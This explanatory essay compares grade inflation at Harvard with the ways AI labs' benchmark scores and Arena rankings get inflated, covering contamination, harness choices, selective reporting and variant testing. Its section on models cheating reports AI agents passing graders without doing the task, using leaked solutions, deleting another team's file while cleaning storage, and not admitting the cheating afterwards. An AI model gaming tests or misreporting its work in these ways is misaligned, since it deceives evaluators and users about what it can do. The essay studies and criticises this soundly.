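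Employers and admissions officers have adjusted to inflated grades. Nationally, the share of employers who screen applicants by grade average fell from 73% before the pandemic to 42%, and many now test skills themselves. The subcommittee also heard that both groups rely on informal networks instead, which favor students with connections.

Lenient grading can also reduce what students learn. Denning and colleagues measured how much higher each high school teacher's grades were than students' test scores and records would predict, and followed students in Los Angeles and Maryland. They controlled for how well the teachers raised test scores and improved behavior. In Los Angeles, a year with math and English teachers who graded one standard deviation more leniently lowered the next year's test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations and the chance of graduating by 0.8 percentage points. In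 Maryland, the chance of graduating fell by only 0.1 points. The Maryland data also include earnings, and students of lenient teachers earned less in the first years after high school. Denning and colleagues estimate that such a teacher reduces students' combined lifetime earnings by $213,872 for each year of teaching.

Leniency about failing grades had different effects. Teachers who were more willing to turn an F into a pass raised graduation rates by 0.2 to 0.5 points and did not lower later test scores. A pass can keep a failing student from repeating the class or dropping out, while a guaranteed A mainly removes a reason to study.

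### Attempts to limit A's

Harvard instructors told Claybaugh that they knew grades were too high but felt unable to lower them, and one called grading a "race to the bottom." About half of those surveyed said they could not give the grades students had earned. Instructors compete for enrollment and fear bad course evaluations, though the college's own analysis found that grades only weakly predict evaluations.

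Other universities had tried milder remedies. Yale circulated data on grades, hoping to shame or persuade its faculty into lowering them, but grades stayed high. Cornell and Dartmouth printed each course's median grade on transcripts to encourage students to take harder courses, but only the most dedicated did. Chan and colleagues had doubted such information would help, since employers in their model already know how many A's a school gives and still can't tell whether the class deserved them. Princeton and Wellesley limited the number of high grades and later dropped the limits.

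In May 2026 Harvard's faculty also voted for a limit, by 458 to 201, according to the Faculty of Arts and Sciences' own account, *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. Starting in fall 2027, the number of A's in each undergraduate course can't exceed 20% of the students plus four, so a class of 10 can have six A's and a class of 100 can have 24. The subcommittee expected A's to fall to about 34% of grades. A course can avoid the cap only by grading students as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, because the subcommittee feared that an easier exemption would soon become the norm.

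The faculty also voted to award honors by average percentile rank. A student who is r-th from the bottom in a class of n gets (r − 1)/(n − 1) for that course. If 20 students in a class of 100 get an A and the rest an A-minus, each A-minus is worth about the 40th percentile. If 70 get an A, it is worth about the 15th. Giving more A's therefore lowers the value of each A and the rank of everyone who misses one.

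A cap on A's is the kind of commitment that Chan and colleagues thought a school could keep, because anyone can count the A's. Its drawback is that the share of A's stays fixed when the quality of the class changes. In the example above, a permanent limit of 30 A's would leave the school slightly worse off than inflation does, because half of the good students in a strong class would get B's. The limit would help a school that cared only twice as much about its good students as about the others and had strong classes 40% of the time, because without the limit it would inflate grades in every ordinary year.

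*Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), by The Harvard Crimson's student editorial board, makes a similar complaint. It argues that students already have to be exceptional to enter the most advanced mathematics and physics courses, and the cap makes them compete against each other for distinction. The board wanted a common grading standard instead of a common distribution of grades, but the student handbook already reserved an A for work of "extraordinary distinction," and most instructors ignored it.

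Grades have started to fall before the cap takes effect. Fox News, citing the student newspaper, reported that the share of A's dropped by nearly seven percentage points after Claybaugh's 2025 report. The subcommittee doubted that urging restraint could work for long, because the first instructors to grade strictly lose students to the rest. The cap may also shift the crowding from A's to A-minuses, which it doesn't limit. Susanna Rinard, who teaches at Harvard, wrote in *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (2026) that she wants everyone who does truly excellent work to be able to get an A-minus.

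Critics worried that Harvard students would lose out to applicants from universities without a cap on A grades, according to Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026). The subcommittee knew of no evidence that this had happened to students at Princeton or Wellesley, and admissions deans said they already adjust for each college's grading. Several of the deans expected other universities to follow Harvard. By November, Yale was debating a cap, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026). Strict grading may spread between universities too, as it does in both of the models where leniency spreads.

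### Degree inflation

Degree inflation is a rise in the credentials that employers demand for the same work. *Dismissed by Degrees* (Fuller and Raman, 2017) measured it by comparing the degrees requested in job advertisements with those held by people already doing the jobs. In 2015, 67% of US advertisements for production supervisors asked for a college degree, but only 16% of working production supervisors had one. Part of the gap may exist because the work had become harder, or because older supervisors started when fewer people went to college. However, *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2020) found that employers raised their requirements more in places where more people were looking for work. More applicants don't make a job harder, so some employers were probably using degrees to screen out applicants.

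Once employers expect a degree, dropping the requirement from job advertisements may not change whom they hire. Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) estimated in *Skills-Based Hiring* that removing degree requirements had affected fewer than one in 700 hires in the previous year.

How wasteful this is depends on whether education builds skill or only reveals it, and economists disagree. Bryan Caplan, in *The Case Against Education* (2018), attributes about 80% of the financial return on education to signaling. Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2022), in *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments*, used changes in Norway's compulsory schooling laws to estimate that share at about 30%, with the rest coming from higher productivity. Clark and Martorell (2014), in *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma*, compared American students who barely passed their final exams with those who barely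 failed. The two groups had nearly the same skills, but only those who passed were sure of a diploma, and having one made little difference to earnings. The last two studies concern fairly low levels of education, so neither settles how much of a college degree's value is signaling.

### What carries over to AI labs

A lab that runs its own benchmarks is much like a school that grades its own students. If its new model gains 15 points, readers can't easily tell whether the model is exceptional or the test setup was generous. The school in Chan and colleagues' model limits grade inflation because it hurts the school's own best graduates. Concern for its reputation can similarly restrain a lab, but only weakly if the lab badly needs to look competitive now.

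Contagion also seems likely, because the leading labs use similar methods and hardware. Their progress tends to coincide, so a large jump by one makes a large jump by another easier to believe. Yang and Yip's free-rider problem fits less well, because it depends on employers paying the same wage to graduates of every university, while customers can pay different prices for different labs' models. It would apply to readers who distrust all labs' self-reported scores equally, since one lab's exaggeration then reduces every lab's credibility.

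Benchmarks also have a fixed maximum, and models bunch up below 100% as students do below 4.0. But when that happens, a test maker can replace the benchmark with a harder one. Harvard's subcommittee rejected the equivalent for grades, a new A+, because it expected the upward pressure to start again. Scores on a harder benchmark can also inflate, but the new test separates the leading models for a while.

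Evaluators can also give an old AI model a new test alongside its successor, as long as the maker keeps the old model available. OpenAI did this when it ran the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on recently discovered software flaws. Nobody can give Harvard's class of 2005 the exams of 2025, which is why people still argue about how much of the rise in grades is inflation. Retesting a model is also cheap. At High effort, Claude Fable 5.2 could attempt every FrontierCode task once for about $900, while an employer who doubts a graduate's transcript may have to work with the graduate for months to learn as much.

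## How can a lab raise a test score without a matching gain in capability?

When a new model scores 15 points higher than the old one, part of the gain may come from how the lab prepared for the test, ran it and reported the results. Some of this is accidental and some is deliberate, and most of it breaks no rules. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that much of the harm from benchmarking comes from normal practices that are defensible on their own.

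### Test questions in the training data

Contamination raises a score because the model remembers answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a model's training data contains 40 of the 200 questions on a test, with their answers. A model that can solve half of all questions unaided gets those 40 right plus half of the other 160, which makes 120, or 60%, 10 points too high. A stronger model that can solve 90% unaided would get 184 right with the same leak, or 92%, a gain of only 2 points. The leak helps the weaker model more and cuts the gap between them from 40 points to 32.

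Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was trained on the test questions, because the leading labs do not publish their training data, and a lower score on new questions may only mean that those are harder. The published score also doesn't show whether a lab cheated by deliberately training on the answers or just picked up the questions in a web crawl.

### Training data that resembles the test

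Branford and Kraft mention the suspicion that developers train on examples chosen to resemble the tasks in SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. They think the effect is similar to memorization. That goes a little far, since such training can also help with bugs the model has never seen. But the examples match the test's kinds of project and task wording more closely than a customer's work does, so the score rises by more than the model's usefulness to that customer.

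Training a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark's breaks no rule, and labs sometimes advertise something close to it. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's professional skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments." Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the professional-work tests in its launch table, up from 18.1% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders don't know how closely the training resembled AutomationBench, so they can't tell how much of that 23-point gain would carry over to a company whose work differs from the test.

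### A favorable test setup

The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate. A model that solves a task with probability 0.6 per attempt scores 60% on average if it gets one attempt. If the lab counts the best of three, the model fails only when all three attempts fail:

1 − (1 − 0.6)³ = 1 − 0.064 = 0.936

The same model now scores about 94%. A rival that solves 80% of tasks on its first attempt is better, but it will look 14 points worse if its lab reports its single-attempt score.

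The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that all tasks are equally hard for the model. If the model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. Real models fall between these two cases. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Four independent attempts at equally hard tasks would have given 96%, so probably many of the tasks Sol failed were beyond it.

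Extra attempts help some users more than others. A programmer with good automatic checks can run a model three times and keep the version that passes, but a lawyer would have to read all three drafts to find the sound one.

Computing time can matter as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores on the foundation's game-playing test at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

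OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning, so the model has to work out the game afresh after every move. The harness also drops the oldest moves once the record of a game passes 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long records instead of cutting them. On the benchmark's public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

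OpenAI wants evaluators to use these settings because its own products use them. ARC Prize keeps the plain harness because it wants to test every lab's model the same way and thinks a future general AI should be able to manage with only the notes it chooses to keep.

Outsiders can see a lab's test setup only if the lab describes it, and they may get a different result when they run the test themselves. Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had published. Reiter calls this gaming, though he grants that OpenAI's changes to the setup could perhaps be justified. A leaderboard can reject a run that ignores its rules, but a lab doesn't have to follow those rules when it announces its own scores.

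### Leaving results out

Suppose two models are equally good, and each leads on 10 of 20 tests by luck. If one lab publishes only the scores from the 10 tests its model won, every score is true, but the model appears to win everywhere.

Picking the best of several runs has a similar but milder effect. Astra's six ARC-AGI-3 scores with OpenAI's harness average 98.3%, but OpenAI's launch table gives the highest, 99.9%. That score came from the High setting. The Max setting allows more reasoning but scored 98.6%, so luck probably raised the top score a little.

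Readers notice a missing score only if they expected to see it. Only 17 of the 40 rows in OpenAI's table include a figure for Claude Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, and Astra does better in 15 of those. Some gaps have ordinary explanations. Fable 5.1 had come out only days earlier, and OpenAI explains in a footnote why it left the model out of three life-science tests.

No general rule requires a lab to publish everything, but presenting results from several models as if they came from one is harder to defend. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said Meta's Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks.

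### One lab's best result against a rival's ordinary one

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released new models within about a week around the start of September 2026. Each had a launch score on DeepSWE, a coding test for AI agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps). Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. By these scores, Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic was well behind. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) called its models "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work," and OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date.

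The four scores come from more than one experiment, as Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, an issue of his AI newsletter. Google and Meta ran their own models and took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard. OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 matches the one in Anthropic's documentation. That figure is lower than the scores of two older Anthropic models in OpenAI's table, Fable 5 at 69.9% and Opus 5 at 73.7%. Either Anthropic's newest model is worse at this kind of task than those two, or the figures came from different setups.

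Scores for the same model on the same benchmark also varied from one lab's table to another. The figures below come from Marie and from OpenAI's table. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer.

| Model and benchmark | In Anthropic's table | In OpenAI's table | In Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
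| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |

OpenAI explains part of the OSWorld difference in a footnote. Its figure covers the tasks that work offline, under the benchmark's official settings, while Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading. On AutomationBench, Meta's figures are so much higher that Marie suspects a different version of the test, different tools or different scoring. A reader who compared GPT-6 Astra's 41.4% in OpenAI's table with its predecessor's 46.7% in Meta's would conclude that the newer model was worse. The order of the models is more stable across tables, with Opus 5 ahead of Sol on AutomationBench in all three.

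Marie doesn't object to quoting a rival's published score, which may be fairer than running the rival's model in an unfamiliar setup. He objects that a lab can give its new model the latest harness, the highest effort and a lot of tuning, then compare it with older or lower-effort results for other models. OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 row shows how large the effect can be. It lists Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, a score OpenAI had blamed on the standard harness in July. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. That is still far ahead of Sol, but about 37 points of the published gap come from the change of harness.

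Google and Meta disclosed where their comparison figures came from. Marie had to infer the source of OpenAI's from matching numbers, such as three Claude scores on Humanity's Last Exam that were identical to Anthropic's. OpenAI did test the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, but it used one of its own models, GPT-5.4, to grade the answers.

### Paying for the test

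In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI promoted its new o3 model partly by citing a record FrontierMath score. Only around then did Epoch disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and it did not yet explain what OpenAI had received in return.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had both the problems and the solutions, except for a set of 50, still unfinished, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any lab's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the funder. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the arrangement.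 Epoch said the contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so.

Epoch also had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, according to its statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online discussion where the dispute began. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the unseen set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

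None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But access to the problems can raise a score without training on the answers. A lab can read them to learn which areas of mathematics to train a model on, or use them to choose between several versions of a model. OpenAI's denial is broad enough to cover both uses, but outsiders couldn't check it, and rival labs didn't have the same access.

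Branford and Kraft argue that a deal like this undermines the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. They seem right about the secrecy, though later scores suggest any advantage to OpenAI was limited. In OpenAI's own launch table, Anthropic's Fable 5 scores 87.8% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0% and behind Astra at 97.6%.

A lab can also influence a test by revising it. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified as a corrected version of SWE-bench, and Reiter suspects that OpenAI chose the corrections that most favored its own models. He agrees that the corrections fix real problems, and he offers no direct evidence for his suspicion.

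### When the model cheats on its own

An honest lab can publish an inflated score, because AI agents sometimes cheat on tasks without anyone asking them to. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, describes two ways this happens. An agent may find the solution during the test, for example in a file that the test's designers left accessible. Or it may satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the checks without fixing the bug. Neither requires contamination, so even a new test is vulnerable.

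Suppose a model solves 50% of the tasks on a test and gets another 10% past the grader by cheating. It will score 60% and rank above a model that solves 55% and never cheats, even though the lab accurately reported the grader's results.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table shows some of the results.

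| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences near the top may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be explained by chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

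Readers can't subtract these cheating rates from benchmark scores, because tests differ in how much they encourage and allow cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have earned its 73.7% on DeepSWE without cheating. But because the rates vary this much between models, cheating probably inflates some models' scores more than others', which can put the models in the wrong order.

The evidence on how often cheating succeeds is mixed. CAISI reported in 2025 that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

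Outsiders who see only the final score cannot detect any of this. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat on some of its cybersecurity tests, and that the models did not reliably admit it afterwards. The institute reviews the records of its test runs by hand before it publishes a score. A lab that skips this step may not know that its score is inflated.

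### The labs' reply

Labs can answer that much of this preparation teaches models things that users want. A model that has practiced office tasks is likely to be more useful in an office, and a harness that preserves a model's reasoning also helps with long jobs outside the test. ARC Prize's figures support the second claim. Across the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, OpenAI's harness used 49% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for.

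Labs also have reasons to want accurate scores. A lab that contaminates its tests can no longer tell which training methods work. Epoch made a similar point when it defended its arrangement with OpenAI. Labs therefore keep private tests, some stricter than the public ones, such as OpenAI's version of ExploitBench built from recent software flaws.

Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol spanned a similar range on private and public tests, which is some evidence that the improvement was real. In OpenAI's table, its scores on private tests rose by 21 points on database migration, 10 on data science, 3 on design and 2 on medicinal chemistry. On four public coding tests, the gains ranged from 1 point to 21. If preparation for public tests explained most of the improvement, the private scores should have risen much less. However, OpenAI wrote the private tests, ran them and decided which results to publish.

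## How can a ranking built on users' votes be gamed?

When users' votes decide a ranking, labs no longer run the test or grade the answers. The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Its visitors vote on answers to their own questions, so there is no answer key to leak. According to Arena (2026), more than 10 million people use the site each month, and users have cast over 82 million votes in total. Arena also sells evaluations, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this service had reached revenue of $100 million a year by June 2026.

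Labs still choose which models to enter, and they can learn from the votes. Both give them ways to climb the ranking without building a more capable model.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives every AI model a strength R and assumes that

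probability that A beats B = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

If A has a strength of 1.3 and B has 1.0, A should win 3.67 / (3.67 + 2.72), or 57%, of the votes between them. Arena's software finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. It can compare two models that were never paired by using their results against shared opponents. Chess's Elo formula uses the same curve, and on its usual scale one unit of strength equals about 174 points, so A leads B by 52 points.

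The gaps near the top are small. When Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the ranking for *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, the first model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes, a gap of about 56 rating points, or roughly 3 points per place.

Chance can easily move a score by that much. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points on the Elo scale. After 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 Elo points. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets 1,000 votes as the minimum for a listing.

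### Private tests and unequal access

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and 12 colleagues, is the most thorough outside audit of Arena. It covers 2 million battles (contests between two answers), 243 models and 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began the audit after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals.

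Their main finding was that a lab could privately test several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see how each one scored, and release the best. The researchers found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 16 more on Arena's separate ranking for questions about images. Google had 10, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

Arena replied that the practice was neither secret nor selective. It had published a policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. That weakens the charge of favoritism, but a policy open to everyone still favors the labs that know about it and have many variants to test.

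Some labs can also learn more from users than others. A lab that serves its own model to Arena sees every question visitors ask that model. The audit estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A lab gets more questions when it enters more variants or when its models appear more often. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

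The two sides also disputed how much of the data goes to open models. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and said the correct one was 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper's revised estimates for open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%.

To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of Arena conversations among their training examples: 0%, 30% or 70%. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Against a similar-sized Meta model, the copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the 30% copy 42.7% and the 70% copy 49.9%. The last figure is 112% higher than the first.

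Arena replied that a fixed test with an AI judge is not evidence about live votes. Rankings on that test, ArenaHard, correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but that might not hold for models trained on Arena conversations. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that training on the test task works on Arena. Visitors also repeat questions, which makes such training more useful. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were asked again word for word in January.

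The researchers call the gain specific to Arena because scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, for the copy trained on the most Arena data. But practice at answering people's questions could make a model better at chatting without helping it much on a multiple-choice exam.

Arena's choice of which models to retire can distort scores too. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though its official list of retired models included only 47. The share of visitors' questions in English had fallen from over 80% to about half in under two years, but a retired model keeps the record it earned on the old questions. In a simulation with four models and changing questions, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the other three. The problem affects open models somewhat more, since Arena had retired nearly 90% of them, compared with 80% of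 proprietary models.

### How much does picking the best variant add?

The researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that the scores' margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap, so the difference was statistical noise.

Both sides are right. If those margins are 95% intervals, two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a lab that can see both scores and keep the higher one gets a better rank from that noise.

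The table shows how much a lab gains on average if its variants are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. The figures in points assume evenly matched opponents whose strength Arena has already estimated precisely.

| Variants tested | Best score's expected excess, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
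| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 14 |

The first few variants help most. Going from 27 to 50 adds only a point or two at 3,000 votes. Tripling the number of votes cuts the gain by about 40%. In Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, the gain from 50 variants and 3,000 votes was about 11 points. That would move a model up three or four places in a ranking with 3 points between places.

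The first version of the paper estimated a gain of about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, objected that this simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width instead of using the Bradley-Terry model. The revised paper simulates votes with that model and estimates that testing 20 variants adds about 50 points, although one of its summary boxes still gives the old estimate.

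Luck can't account for most of a 50-point gain if each variant gets thousands of votes. The best of 20 variants is expected to score 1.9 standard deviations above their average, so a 50-point gain would require a standard deviation of about 27 points. After 3,000 votes each, chance alone produces a standard deviation of only about 6 points. Nearly all of the gain would have to come from finding a variant that voters actually prefer. The researchers' second experiment also supports this. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap more than twice its standard error.

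Arena sees nothing wrong with that kind of gain because it thinks a good benchmark should help a lab find its best model. It also said it publishes a score only for the model a lab releases, so labs can't just report the highest score from their tests. Willison found this reply disappointing because it didn't address the selection problem. A lab can still use the private scores to choose which variant to release.

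### The Llama 4 case

Arena's defense works only if the lab releases the variant voters liked and voters like what is useful. Both conditions were in doubt when Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Maverick, one of Meta's new models, went straight to second place on Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one users could get. Skila AI's *Meta's Llama 4 Topped Every Benchmark* (2026) reports that the entered version scored 1,417 and the released model ranked 32nd.

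A drop of 30 places is probably too large to be explained by luck in picking the best-scoring variant, which adds 22 points for the best of 27 even with only 1,000 votes each. More likely, Meta entered a version it had tuned to please voters and then released a different one.

In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had not followed its policy the way it expects developers to, and should have stated plainly that the model it entered, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental," had been tuned to appeal to voters. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers, added the public version to the ranking and promised to update its rules.

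Yann LeCun made his remark about the Llama 4 team's use of different models in a Financial Times interview as he was leaving Meta. In the same interview, he said the results "were fudged a little bit," according to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*. He was talking about Llama 4's benchmarks in general, and he may not have seen the work up close, since he has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. Another Meta executive, Ahmad Al-Dahle, had earlier blamed differences between cloud services when outsiders couldn't reproduce the company's results, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

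LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved in the episode and sidelined the whole generative AI group, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Users caught the problem only because Meta released a noticeably different model. If Meta had released the conversational version, the score would have been accurate, but readers would still have had to guess how much of it came from the model's conversational style.

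Arena can correct for some of the stylistic features that win votes. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a ranking that controls for an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the method attributes that advantage to length rather than to the model. This works only for features that software can count, and flattery or a cheerful tone is harder to count than bold text.

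### What Arena has changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish every private score and limit how many variants a lab can test at once, perhaps to three. Arena did neither. Its rules now explicitly allow labs to test several variants before release, and it still shares the results only with the lab. A lab can withdraw an unreleased model partway through a test, but nobody can stop the test of a public model.

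Since September 18, 2025, Arena has marked scores from private testing as "preliminary" until the released model collects enough fresh votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Suppose a lab picks the best of 27 equally good variants after 2,000 votes each. The winner's score starts out about 16 points too high, and another 2,000 votes on the released model reduce the excess to 8. Because fresh votes correct the score gradually, news coverage of a launch may be over before the correction is complete.

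Under a separate rule, a lab can have a model listed before its official release if it confirms in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. Such a rule would have covered the Llama 4 case.

Arena also responded to other parts of the audit. In June 2025 it began keeping a public list of retired models, and in July it started giving less weight to battles between models that appear often. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena also promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 1, 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it, but under the current rules it promises to share only a fraction of the data.

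Arena also guards against dishonest or careless voters. A visitor who knows which model is which could vote for a favorite, so Arena discards conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity. These account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also found that visitors in a new type of battle favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using, and it began correcting for both biases in May 2026.

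AutoEval, a newer tool that Arena trained on millions of past votes, may make selection easier. It predicts how people would vote and can rank a new model in under an hour. For models released after its training data ended, its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the live one. Arena suggests using it to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full test with human voters. A lab that did so could search far more than 27 variants for the one voters would like most.

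### Extra copies as lottery tickets

A lab can also exploit luck by publicly entering the same model more than once. Each copy gets its own votes, so its score has its own chance error, and the lab benefits from whichever copy scores highest. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect.

If ten labs each enter one model and all ten models are equally good, each lab has a 10% chance of coming first. If one lab instead enters three copies of its model, it holds 3 of the 12 entries, so its chance rises to 25% and every other lab's falls to about 8%.

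An extra copy also adds a competitor for every other model. That can help or hurt the lab's original model, but Hays and colleagues prove that the effect is small when there are many models and many votes. Under those conditions, submitting another copy benefits any lab whose model has a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking the lab cares about. This could be the overall ranking or a narrower one, such as open-weight models or models below a certain price.

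Hays and colleagues estimated how much copies might help in practice by simulating new votes, treating Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the truth. A single extra copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were largest in the rankings for coding, expert questions and long conversations, which averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Models in the crowded middle gained most, while those at the top had little room to rise.

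Arena lists close variants of the same model. In July 2026, for example, it added Claude Opus 5 to its text ranking twice, at the High and Max effort settings. These are not copies in the paper's sense, because customers have good reason to compare settings that differ in price, but chance still affects each entry's score separately.

Under the proposed remedy, which Hays and colleagues call You-Rank-We-Rank, each lab ranks its own models before the results are in. No model may then score higher than any model its lab ranked above it. Suppose a lab enters two copies, A and B, and ranks A first. If A scores 1,310 and B scores 1,322, the platform lowers B to 1,310. If A scores 1,322 and B scores 1,310, both scores stand. Either way, the lab's best score is A's, so the lab gains nothing by entering B, and the platform doesn't need to know that the two are copies.

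In the simulations, this removed nearly all of the benefit of extra copies, although a few models still gained up to about two places. It also made the overall ranking more accurate, because labs know something about which of their models are better. The ranking stayed more accurate even when labs made a fair number of mistakes in ordering their own models, and the improvement disappeared only when mistakes became very common.

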